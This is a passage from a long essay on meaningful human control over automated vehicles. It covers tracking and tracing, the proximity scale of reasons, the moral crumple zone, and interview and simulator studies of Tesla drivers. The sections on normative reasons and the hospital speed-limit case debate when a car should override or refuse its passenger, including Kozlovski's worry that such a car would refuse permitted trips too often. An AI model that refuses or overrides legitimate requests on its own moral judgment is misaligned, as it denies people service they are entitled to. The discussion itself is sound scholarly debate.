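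On Köhler's view, Waymo may also be responsible, because it was using the car to run a taxi service. That depends on whether it took enough care. It should have tested whether assistants could reliably recognise a school bus's signals from what the car sends them. Another question is why a single "No" was enough to set the car moving again after it had stopped for the bus. The assistant neither made nor owned the car, but anyone who gives safety advice has a duty to be careful. The assistant would be to blame if they had a clear view of the flashing lights and did not look properly. If the picture was dark or blurred, they might not be, though perhaps they should have said that they could not tell.

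Waymo's earlier record matters on either view, because a company that knows its cars have repeatedly made the same mistake cannot plausibly say that the next one was unforeseeable. In December 2025, Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after a series of similar incidents. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the company said it had fully deployed the fix by 17 November, but the regulator found that most of the reported incidents happened after that date. The Austin car passed the bus in January. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles.

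The two views differ more about the assistant. If the car and the assistant were partners, the assistant took part in passing the bus, even if the answer was an honest mistake. If the car was Waymo's tool, the assistant is responsible only for the quality of the advice. The second view seems fairer to an employee who spent a few seconds on a question and may have had no idea what the car would do with the answer.

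They also differ about cars that nobody supervises. Suppose a manufacturer sells a self-driving car and then stops monitoring and updating it, and the car later hits someone while its owner is asleep in the back. Nyholm limits the argument from collaboration to vehicles that people can control and update, and accepts that there could be real responsibility gaps where people have lost control. Köhler can still hold the manufacturer responsible for selling a car that needed supervision it was not going to get, and the owner too if the owner knew. Nyholm would probably want to blame them as well, since he says it is imperative to build only machines that we can update or at least stop. But the reason for blaming them would be that they put a dangerous car on the road, whether or not they were collaborating with it.

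## Tracking: making a vehicle answer to human reasons

The Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus after consulting a person, so involving a human does not guarantee that a vehicle will do what people have good reason to want. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had made much the same complaint years earlier and asked for "meaningful" human control instead.

### From weapons to cars

In March 2013 a British minister told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only a small technical step and could be legal. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the campaign group Article 36 objected that some human involvement was not enough, since a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. It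 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. A human would have to take a positive action to start each attack, and the people responsible for it would need enough information about the target and its surroundings and would be accountable for the result.

Moyes's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) says that Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and that others had since used it in different ways. Many dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* pointed out that this left it unclear whether humans should control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* adds that even supporters of the idea have not settled what it requires.

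Governments have not settled it either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026, members of the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

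Article 36's requirements would not transfer well to cars, because there could be no robotaxis if a human had to take a positive action before every manoeuvre. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) therefore looked for a kind of control that people can have without operating the machine. They also wanted it to exclude people who operate the machine in name only, such as someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. They started from the philosophy of free will.

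### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza wanted to explain how people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes like everything else. They look at the process in the person that led to the action, which they call the mechanism. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism meets two conditions.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that a person acting from it would recognise strong reasons for or against an act, and act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He knows that he should go out, but the phobia keeps him indoors because the mechanism that governs what he does cannot respond to that reason. The hypothetical circumstances serve only to test the mechanism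 a person actually has, much as people judge a glass to be fragile by what would happen if it fell.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. Victims of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that somebody else gave them. By contrast, someone who tosses a coin to decide an important matter has chosen to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the outcome.

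Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system rather like that coin. Some philosophers hold that human decision-making extends beyond the brain into the tools people use. If so, an automated vehicle can be part of the mechanism through which people act, and the two conditions apply to the people and the machine together. Responsiveness to reasons becomes *tracking*, which requires that the system's behaviour vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant humans. Ownership becomes *tracing*, which requires a human who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Meaningful human control requires both.

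A robotaxi's own agency does not prevent it from being part of someone else's decision mechanism, because it is at most a minimal agent. Nobody thinks of a taxi driver as part of the passenger's decision mechanism, but the driver is a moral agent who can answer for the driving. Extending Fischer and Ravizza's theory to vehicles does change it, however. They were concerned with one person, who both has the reasons and answers for the act. With a vehicle, the reasons may be a lawmaker's and the person who answers may be an engineer.

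### What it takes to track something

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain what knowledge is. For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it varies with the facts. Suppose a viewer sees Roger Federer serve for the Wimbledon title, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. But rain had stopped play, the BBC was showing the previous year's final, and Federer won later that day. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

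Applied to a car approaching a zebra crossing, his two conditionals become:

- If there were no pedestrian on the crossing, the car would not register one.
- If there were a pedestrian on the crossing, the car would register one.

These conditionals cover situations that have not happened, so a good record does not establish that they hold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new photographs correctly by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to classify both animals correctly against many backgrounds.

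A driving system could have the same flaw. If nearly all the pedestrians in its training data were on crossings, it might have learned to rely on painted stripes to detect them. It would work well until someone crossed the road elsewhere. No real system is right in every possible situation, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that engineers need a threshold of reliability that suits the purpose, but they do not say where it should be.

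To track human reasons, a vehicle must register the relevant facts and respond to them as those reasons require. Alpamayo-1.5 often planned paths into obstacles that it had represented, so it was tracking the obstacles but not the reason people have for avoiding them. A system can also fail by missing the facts. A car may brake for every truck it detects, as its designers wanted, and still hit one that its cameras misclassify as sky.

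The system must therefore track both the world and human moral reasons, and a change in either should change what it does. If a city lowers the speed limit outside a school because children have started crossing there, the car should slow down. If an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on, drivers have a new reason to pull over, so the car has to detect the siren and pull over.

The definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose they must be. A car can meet the condition without responding to its driver's reasons if it responds to the relevant reasons of designers or lawmakers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a car should always follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's unusual interpretation of them.

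A well-chosen operational design domain can also make up for what the software cannot do. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it runs only in lanes that cyclists cannot enter.

A system can be under meaningful human control and still do something terrible. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons. Their account is meant to determine whether humans are in control, and people in control can do wrong. But it is hard to see how the commander's reasons can be the "relevant moral reasons" in their definition. They admit that deciding which reasons are relevant is itself a moral question.

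### Near and distant reasons

Traffic psychologists already had a theory of control. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into three levels, each of which constrains the one below it. The driver plans the trip at the strategic level, chooses manoeuvres such as overtaking at the tactical level, and steers, brakes and accelerates at the operational level.

On Michon's theory, someone controls a vehicle at some level as long as it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations. This condition is easy to meet. A robotaxi passenger who enters a destination has strategic control, and the software has operational control, but we can't tell from this whether anyone has the kind of control that responsibility requires. The theory also considers only the driver.

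The philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio extended the three levels into a "proximity scale", which orders human reasons by how closely they bear on what the vehicle does. The table gives an example of each kind of reason, from most proximal to most distal.

| Reason | Example | Michon's level | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Brake now | Operational | Driver |
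| Intention to manoeuvre | Overtake the van | Tactical | Driver |
| Plan | Get home safely this evening | Strategic | Driver or passenger |
| Norm | Keep to the speed limit | None | Lawmakers |
| Value | Protect human life | None | Society |

Distal reasons usually come earlier and are more complex, and they affect the vehicle through more proximal reasons. A plan to get home, for example, explains a right turn only because the turn is on the route home. The exact delay before the vehicle responds does not change how proximal a reason is. A rover on Mars takes about 14 minutes to respond to a person steering it from Earth, but "steer left" is still the most proximal reason.

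People often have distal reasons without proximal ones. Someone who takes a taxi to the station wants to catch a train, and may have no view about lanes or braking. A vehicle that responded only to immediate intentions would be useless to this passenger.

### A rule for conflicts

Reasons on the scale can conflict, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple algorithm for dealing with this:

1. Follow a proximal reason only if it conflicts with no more distal reason.
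2. Among the reasons that rule 1 allows, follow the most proximal.

In their example, Lucy distrusts automation and drives herself home through thick fog. The car lets her, because her wish to steer doesn't conflict with any more distal reason. Then she heads for a wrecked car that she cannot see. Her intention to keep going conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car swerves around the wreck. Her neighbour John reaches the same spot and wants to drive on without helping. His car pulls over against his will, because the legal duty to help crash victims is more distal than his plan to go home.

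In a harder case, a passenger's friend is bleeding badly on the back seat. The speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour, and the passenger wants the car to do 80 all the way to the hospital. Rule 1 excludes this wish because it conflicts with the speed limit, which is more distal. The plan to reach the hospital and the intention to take the next left, which is the quickest way there, do not conflict with the limit. By rule 2, the car turns left and drives to the hospital at 50.

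Good reasons support this result. The car still takes the friend to hospital and refuses only the illegal part of the request. Refusing that part protects pedestrians from a frightened passenger who may be misjudging the danger, and the car cannot easily tell whether a passenger has a real emergency or is late for a flight. The delay is also fairly small, since driving three kilometres without stops at 50 km/h instead of 80 km/h adds about 80 seconds.

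But 80 seconds could matter to someone losing blood, particularly if it is three in the morning and the street is empty. The speed limit exists to protect life, which is a more distal reason than the limit itself. If keeping to 50 endangers the friend, the limit conflicts with that value, and rule 1 excludes the limit as well.

The algorithm has no rule for whether an excluded reason can still exclude others. If it can, the limit and the wish to do 80 are both excluded, and the car has no guidance about its speed. If it can't, the limit no longer counts against doing 80. But doing 80 also endangers anyone who steps into the road, so the value of protecting life counts both for and against speeding. The scale cannot settle this conflict because both claims are equally distal, so somebody has to weigh a small risk to strangers against a larger risk to the friend.

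Lawmakers could help by adding an emergency exception to the speed limit, though the car would then have to recognise an emergency. The more general problem is that a distal reason may not be important. A rule against stopping in a bus lane is more distal than a passenger's wish to stop because they cannot breathe, but it matters much less.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the algorithm only as an illustration. They say it favours safety and social rules over individual freedom, and that other designers could choose differently. The scale is more useful as a checklist of reasons a designer might forget than as a method for ranking them.

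### Why more automation can mean more control

The fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 shows why the checklist can be useful. If only immediate intentions counted, the driver would have been in control of the car. It was built to slow down when he pressed the brake, and he would have lived if he had pressed it in time. Tesla relied on this kind of control in its defence, saying that he had ignored several warnings to put his hands back on the wheel.

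The driver also had a more distal reason, to arrive alive. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the car failed to respond to it twice. It did not detect the truck just before the crash, and earlier it had not detected that the driver was in no position to step in. He had not touched the controls for a long time, in effect handing over the driving to a car that could not drive safely without him. A better system would have detected this conflict and acted on it, for example by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane once he failed to respond.

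Both improvements would require more automation. A car that does more by itself can therefore be under more human control, provided the extra automation makes it respond better to the relevant human reasons. Control in this sense doesn't require operating the machine. For example, when a driver stamps on the pedal in a car with anti-lock brakes, the system repeatedly releases the brakes against the driver's immediate command, so the driver can still steer around an obstacle.

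The Cruise car in San Francisco that hit a pedestrian and then pulled over by itself shows why the proviso matters. People often have reason to want the road cleared after a collision, but the car did not respond to the much stronger reason not to move while the pedestrian was underneath it. A car with less automation might have stayed where it was. Extra automation in a supervised car may also make the driver even less attentive, so the designer has to consider whether the car will respond to people's reasons when the driver has stopped watching.

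### The reasons people have and the reasons they act on

Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks the whole account is ambiguous, because "reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, which many philosophers take to be a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. The two can differ when someone is mistaken. Suppose a driver chooses a route over a bridge because she believes the bridge is open, but a flood has closed it. She has a motivating reason to drive to the bridge but no normative reason. A car that tracked her motivating reasons would take her there, whereas one that tracked her normative reasons would go another way.

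Writers on tracking had mostly described reasons as intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. A person with an irresistible addiction responds to motivating reasons, since they want the high, believe the drug will provide it, and take the drug. They lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons to stop. The proximity scale still applies, since there are normative and motivating reasons at every distance. On this reading, however, the weapon in the unlawful attack does not track the relevant reasons after all.

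Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that a car which tracked only normative reasons would refuse too often. It would rightly refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for a user who wanted revenge. But it would also refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund, because he has strong normative reasons not to go. That refusal seems wrong.

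Veluwenkamp could reply that people's authority over their own lives is itself a normative reason for a car to go where its passenger asks. That would explain the difference between the two cases fairly well, since the flower bed belongs to someone else. The college fund is less clear, because the child has a stake in it. Kozlovski discusses another solution, a "moral operational design domain", in which designers would set explicit moral limits on what the car may take into account. They could exclude a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination.

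A woman's reason to visit her mother in hospital is *agent-relative* if it depends on the patient being her mother. It is *agent-neutral* if it depends only on the happiness a visit would produce, because then anyone who could produce as much happiness would have an equally strong reason to go. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

If all reasons are agent-neutral, as utilitarianism implies, then when a car brakes for a child, the fact that the child would otherwise be hurt is a reason for the driver, the engineer and the transport minister alike. We therefore can't tell from the car's tracking of that reason who was in control, or who would have been responsible if the car had failed to brake. Veluwenkamp concludes that if tracking is supposed to help identify the responsible person, the account is incompatible with utilitarianism and any other theory on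 which all reasons are agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but then they would have to reject a popular family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but then they could no longer use guidance control to support the account. The third option, which Veluwenkamp prefers, is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing instead.

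It seems right that tracking does not identify the responsible person, and accepting this does little damage to the account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already allow a car to track the reasons of lawmakers, and nobody would blame lawmakers for every crash. The commander is also to blame for the unlawful attack, whether or not the weapon tracked the right reasons. Tracking can then focus on whether the vehicle does what there is good reason for it to do. Veluwenkamp adds that meaningful human control would be needed even without responsibility gaps, to ensure that the correct person has the control that responsibility requires.

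### Reasons that do not settle what to do

Even a car that tracked every normative reason might not have a single right thing to do. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, but they don't seem to be exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually wouldn't.

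Driving involves similar choices on a smaller scale. One route may be quicker but pass more homes, while another is quieter but burns more fuel. There may be good reasons for both and no fact about which is better overall.

Kozlovski argues that none of the proposals for tracking deals with reasons that fail to settle a choice, which are often normative reasons. A moral operational design domain removes some reasons from consideration, but those that remain may still leave the choice open. The proximity scale would help only if each reason had a numerical value, and Kozlovski doubts that such different reasons share a common unit. It would be absurd, for instance, to calculate the ideal response to a mutiny by assigning points to justice, deterrence and reconciliation.

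The objection to the scale is partly unfair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the order of reasons matters, and people can order things without a unit of measurement. But Kozlovski is right that the order will not always settle what to do. In the hospital case, it did not decide between the options because the same value supported both.

Kozlovski describes two ways of choosing when reasons don't settle which option is better, and leaves it to future research whether either would work for tracking. One is to pick a more precise definition of "better". A company might decide that the better route is the quicker one unless it passes more than a certain number of homes. The definition would be somewhat arbitrary, but passengers and residents could find out what it was. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that people can give themselves a new reason to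 choose an option by committing themselves to it. A car probably could not do this, but a passenger could, by telling the car to prefer quiet roads. Some authors would rather have the system make no recommendation in such cases. That might suit a program that advises a bank on loans, but a car approaching a junction has to take one of the routes.

The problem is less serious for tracking than it may appear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the relevant reasons, and a car can do that by choosing any option those reasons support. It would fail only if it chose an option the reasons rule out, such as a short cut across a playground. This still leaves open who should choose among the acceptable options, which we cannot determine from a scale of reasons.

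### Does the phrase mean too much?

Some critics doubt that "meaningful human control" is a single idea. The philosopher Scott Robbins examines each word of the phrase. "Meaningful" might describe the control, or the human, who must be competent to exercise it. The human might be a designer, an operator, a government or someone the system affects, and might control the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the places where anyone may use the system. Robbins cycles in the city and often tries to catch a driver's eye before deciding what to do. Eye contact with a passenger doesn't help when software is driving, so the cyclist loses some control even if everyone in the car keeps theirs.

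The philosopher Jovana Davidovic complains that people call for human control without saying what it is for. She lists five purposes: safety, responsibility, dignity, democratic consent and trust in institutions. These purposes can require different designs. If the purpose is safety, engineers should put a human wherever tests show that this reduces errors, and nowhere else. If the purpose is public trust, a company might keep a backup driver in the car even if the driver doesn't make it safer. More recently, Davidovic (2025) calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can control military AI in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*.

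One reply is that the phrase was never meant to be precise. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control*, treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that people still have to work out together what the control should involve. That is a reasonable defence of a slogan for diplomats, who may need to agree on a direction before the details, but it is of little use to an engineer who has to decide when a car should override its driver.

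Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a better reply, since they give "meaningful human control" a definite meaning. Their account serves more than one of Davidovic's purposes, which Veluwenkamp's proposal helps to separate. Tracking would mainly serve safety and other human values, and tracing would serve responsibility. Tracking could cover the cyclist's interests if designers count other road users among the relevant humans. A car could then respond to them by signalling that it has detected the cyclist.

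Robbins worries more specifically that a machine could meet the tracking condition without any human taking part in its decisions. It would then have human-like control without a human being in control. This is a fair criticism of tracking alone, and it explains why the account also needs tracing. A car might stop for every school bus and still not be under meaningful human control, if nobody understood how it worked or accepted responsibility for what it did.

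## Tracing: finding a person who understands and can answer

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using a system to understand what it can and cannot do, and to recognise that others may fairly hold them responsible for what it does. This condition corresponds to ownership in the theory of guidance control.

In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving*, Santoni de Sio and colleagues count practical skill as part of the knowledge that tracing requires. A driver may know that a driving system sometimes misses a truck crossing the road, yet be unable to notice the mistake and brake in time. The paper also leaves open whether the person who satisfies the tracing condition is the person whose reasons the car tracks.

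One person has to meet both demands. Suppose an engineer knows a car's weaknesses but regards crashes as the driver's problem, while the driver accepts full responsibility but has never heard of the weaknesses. The engineer has little reason to fix them, and the driver does not know what to guard against.

### The driver and the maker in 2016

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues think something like this happened in the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 (*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, 2020). Tesla's manual for the Model S warned that "many unforeseen circumstances can impair the operation" of the system and told drivers to be ready to act immediately. So people at Tesla knew that the car could not always drive safely by itself, but the company made the driver responsible for dealing with this. Calvert and colleagues take such disclaimers as a sign that the designers did not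 fully see themselves as responsible.

The driver, by contrast, could be expected to realise that people would blame him if he failed to watch the road. But research on attention suggests that drivers cannot watch an automated system closely for long, and Calvert and colleagues doubt that he could properly judge either the car's ability to react or his own. On their analysis, nobody had both Tesla's knowledge and the driver's responsibility.

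The weakest step is the inference from the disclaimer. A company usually writes one because it knows that people may blame it. If tracing required only an awareness of possible blame, Tesla's lawyers would have met the requirement. It makes more sense to require the person to accept that the blame could be fair, and a disclaimer is some evidence that a company does not accept this.

The same analysis fits an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The system detected her six seconds before impact and determined that the car needed to brake 1.3 seconds before impact. It neither braked nor warned the operator, because Uber had disabled its emergency braking manoeuvres and had not designed it to give a warning. The operator was distracted and reacted less than a second before the collision. Prosecutors later charged the operator. Somebody at Uber must have known that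 the car relied entirely on a human in an emergency, since the company had set it up that way.

An investigator finds the gap by asking whether the human is able to take over. Asking only who was operating these cars would not reveal it, because the software drives until the human takes over, so one or the other is always in control. Calvert and colleagues add that a crash does not prove there was a gap, because an attentive human driver might also have hit the truck or the pedestrian.

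### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the reputation of the system and its makers. They are usually the person closest to the machine, such as the driver or the operator of a test car.

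Drivers are particularly exposed to this because their job is to watch for rare events, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people doing this start to miss them. Later research suggests that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands too little of it, so a driver with nothing to do may be less able to cope with a sudden emergency than one who has been busy. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described a further irony of automation. Operators get less practice because the machine does the routine work, but they still have to take over when something goes wrong, which is when skill matters most.

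A more reliable system can therefore make drivers worse at supervising it. A driver who has to correct the steering every minute stays involved, but one whose car needs help once in three months has seen little reason to keep watching.

Training might help, but it is unclear who should provide it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a discussion among 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure buyers understand their car's assistance features. Some doubted that drivers could learn to supervise automation at all. The group urged carmakers not to make monitoring a key part of the driver's job.

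This does not excuse every driver. Someone who decides to watch a film at the wheel has made a choice, unlike someone whose attention drifts after an hour of trying to watch the road. But a driver's bad choice does not clear the company, particularly if it could have predicted that many drivers would make the same one.

### Scoring the people in the chain

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, listed the main components of the vehicle and the driver, to help manufacturers and licensing authorities trace human control through the system. The same research group devised an "evaluation cascade" that turns tracing into a score. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, an assessor rates each person or system involved on a six-point scale, apparently from 0 to 5, for each of four aspects:

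- **A.** Exerting operational control over the vehicle.
- **B.** Human involvement.
- **C.** Understanding the system and being able to use it.
- **D.** Understanding one's own moral responsibility for it.

For each of the four aspects, the assessor keeps only the best score anyone achieved. The assessor then works down the list, at each step keeping the lower of the new score and the one carried down, so the final result is the lowest of the four best scores.

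The published example is a dual-mode car, which either a human or the software can drive:

| Aspect | Best score | Score carried down |
|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | 4 |
| C. Understanding and ability | 2 | 2 |
| D. Moral responsibility | 2 | 2 |

The car gets 2 out of 5, the lowest of its individual scores. An average would have given it 3.25, so good operational control would have partly hidden the fact that nobody understood the system well or fully recognised their responsibility.

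Training the driver might raise C to 4, but the total would stay at 2 until someone also had a better grasp of their responsibility. If C and D both rose to 4, the car would score 4, and any further improvement would require more human involvement. Better steering would not raise the total, since operational control already has the top score. An engineer could also raise both C and D by understanding the car and accepting responsibility for it.

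But the cascade has a flaw, because it picks the best score for each aspect separately. Suppose an assessor gave these scores to a car like the 2016 Tesla (the numbers are invented):

| Person | Understanding | Responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Best score | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If A and B had the same scores as in the published example, the cascade would give this car 4 out of 5, because it would combine the engineer's knowledge with the driver's sense of responsibility, although neither person has both. Taking the lower score for each person, and then the highest of those, corrects this and gives 1. In the published example, this method could not have given a result above 2, because nobody scored higher than 2 on understanding or responsibility.

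The scores are also subjective, and there is no pass mark. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the theory does not determine how much control a person needs before it is right to hold them responsible. They acknowledge that most of their applications of the theory were desk research or simulations, with little feedback from use on real roads.

### What Tesla drivers say they do

Interviews with people who use these systems every day provide some of that feedback. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, reanalysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, leaving out the four in German. The interviews averaged 78 minutes, and the interviewers had recruited most of the drivers through online groups for Tesla owners. Both systems were Level 2. Autopilot was mainly for highways, while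 Full Self-Driving Beta also made turns on city streets, and Tesla offered it only to selected owners in the United States and Canada.

The researchers based their test of tracing on Tesla's instructions, which required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to correct the car, and remain responsible for it. The table shows how many drivers mentioned each theme.

| Instruction | Theme | Drivers |
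|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Both hands | 39 |
| | One hand | 13 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 16 |
| Stay alert | Watching the surroundings | 17 |
| | Attention on highways | 7 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 26 |
| Be ready to correct | Hands ready to steer | 19 |
| | Feet ready for the pedals | 10 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 28 |
| Remain responsible | Agrees | 19 |

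A driver who did not mention a theme may still have agreed with it, so these figures are not survey percentages. This matters most for responsibility, because the published list of questions does not include one about it, and the researchers inferred agreement from the comments of drivers who read the question aloud. Nothing suggests that the other 80 drivers denied being responsible.

Those who did comment clearly accepted responsibility. "The responsibility is definitely mine," one said. But this did not always lead to careful supervision. One driver kept just enough weight on the wheel to register on the sensor that checks for hands, and another jiggled the wheel whenever a prompt appeared. Drivers were generally more alert with Full Self-Driving Beta, which they trusted less, than with Autopilot on the highway. One said they were "hyper aware" with the beta system. Another had grown comfortable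 with the car and no longer paid full attention on familiar roads.

Some drivers said instead that automation made them more attentive because they could look further ahead and check their mirrors more often. That may be true of them, but it is hard to verify from an interview. People who join Tesla forums probably like the technology more than most drivers do, and most people don't like admitting to a researcher that they drive carelessly.

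Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully meets the conditions for meaningful human control. Their evidence supports this, although their measure of knowledge is rather limited. A driver may know the rule about hands on the wheel and still break it. Tracing also requires more than knowing the rule, because the driver must understand when the car is likely to fail.

The researchers also tested tracking by comparing what drivers said about four safety features with Tesla's descriptions and with how safe the drivers felt. For lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring, more than 80% of the relevant comments described a feature that worked as intended and felt safe. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent, and several drivers complained of "phantom braking" for obstacles that were not there. Whenever a feature did not work as Tesla described, the driver viewed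 it negatively. But some features worked as described and still felt unsafe, such as when the car stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked cars. A driver's unease may therefore show that a feature's designers did not track what drivers want, but it does not show that the feature malfunctioned.

### Behaviour and the sense of control

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to test whether drivers who feel in control react any better than those who do not, which an interview cannot show. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual reality headset and drove along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles. They could steer but had no pedals.

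After one trial without automation, each person drove eight trials with software that helped to steer. Four trials used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the software could turn the wheel at the same time. The other four used traded control, in which a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the software gradually took over again after the driver let go. In every automated trial, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the car would have hit them if the driver had not stepped in.

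After each automated trial, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10. The researchers had predicted 15 links between five of these ratings and the way people drove:

| Rating | Predicted links | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | 5 | One significant link, in the opposite direction to the prediction |
| The car understood me | 2 | One confirmed |
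| I understood the car | 2 | None |
| We were working together | 4 | None |
| I felt responsible | 2 | None |

The confirmed link was that the more the driver and the software pushed against each other when steering, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Contrary to what George and colleagues expected, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014).

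George and colleagues suggest this happens because a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in control. They favor this over complacency, the idea that drivers who feel in control may relax and react late. Complacency would predict slower reactions where people feel more in control, but people both reacted faster and seemed to feel more in control under shared control than under traded control.

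It may also be a coincidence. If none of the links were real, 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 0.75 false positives on average. The result for steering conflict would survive a strict correction for multiple tests, which requires p to be below about 0.003, but the result for reaction time would not. A study of 24 people could also easily miss real links, so the 13 it did not find may still exist.

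The comparison between the two kinds of steering was more successful, with four of eight predictions confirmed. Under shared control, people reacted faster, intervened more often, used less force and kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist. In an exploratory analysis, they also gave shared control higher ratings for control, understanding, cooperation, safety and trust. Both driving and ratings were therefore better under shared control, but how well people drove in an individual trial mostly did not correspond to how they felt about it.

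### Is feeling in control evidence of control?

Feeling in control is weak evidence at best of having control. A child with a toy steering wheel in the back seat may feel very much in control. George and colleagues similarly note that drivers can report feeling in control even when they have little ability or authority to affect the outcome. In their experiment, some participants felt that the car understood them, but the software was following a prerecorded path and could not adapt to anyone. The participants were responding to a lack of resistance from the steering wheel.

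The feeling of control may still be useful to designers. A driver who feels the car resisting them may hesitate or push too hard, and a driver who feels in control may be more willing to step in. But a company could improve the feeling without improving the control, and a regulator who relied on drivers' ratings would miss this. For example, the company could make the wheel easier to turn in a car that still gives no warning when its software fails.

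Feelings matter more when assessing responsibility, because tracing requires a person to recognise their own responsibility. If drivers say they feel responsible, that is fairly direct evidence that they do. In the simulator, drivers rated their responsibility highly under both kinds of steering, even though they had no brakes. George and colleagues think telling people beforehand that they were responsible was enough to make them accept it, whether or not they could do what was asked of them.

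In this way, someone can willingly end up in a moral crumple zone. A conscientious driver may accept blame for a crash they had no realistic chance of preventing, and a company can encourage this with a line in the manual. The driver's sincerity meets one demand of tracing, but the driver still lacks the knowledge or skill that would make the blame fair.

### When nobody in the car can answer

Tracing allows the person who answers for a car to be outside it. *Automated vehicles how to keep humans in control*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, suggests that this person could be a passenger, an employee in a control centre or, less directly, the designer. For cars at Levels 4 and 5, Calvert and colleagues list only the designer of the driving system, but add that the national authorities that approve vehicles might also be candidates.

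The designer is the most plausible of these for a robotaxi. A passenger knows almost nothing about how the car works. A remote assistant knows more, but may not know how the car will use an answer, as with the school bus in Austin. The engineers who designed the car to request help are in a position to know how it will use the answer.

It is reasonable to expect a designer to know from tests where the car tends to fail and how often, and to know which situations the tests have not covered. Requiring complete knowledge would rule out everyone, because nobody can identify everything a large neural network has learned. At Cruise, for instance, someone should have known what the car would do after a collision if a pedestrian was underneath it.

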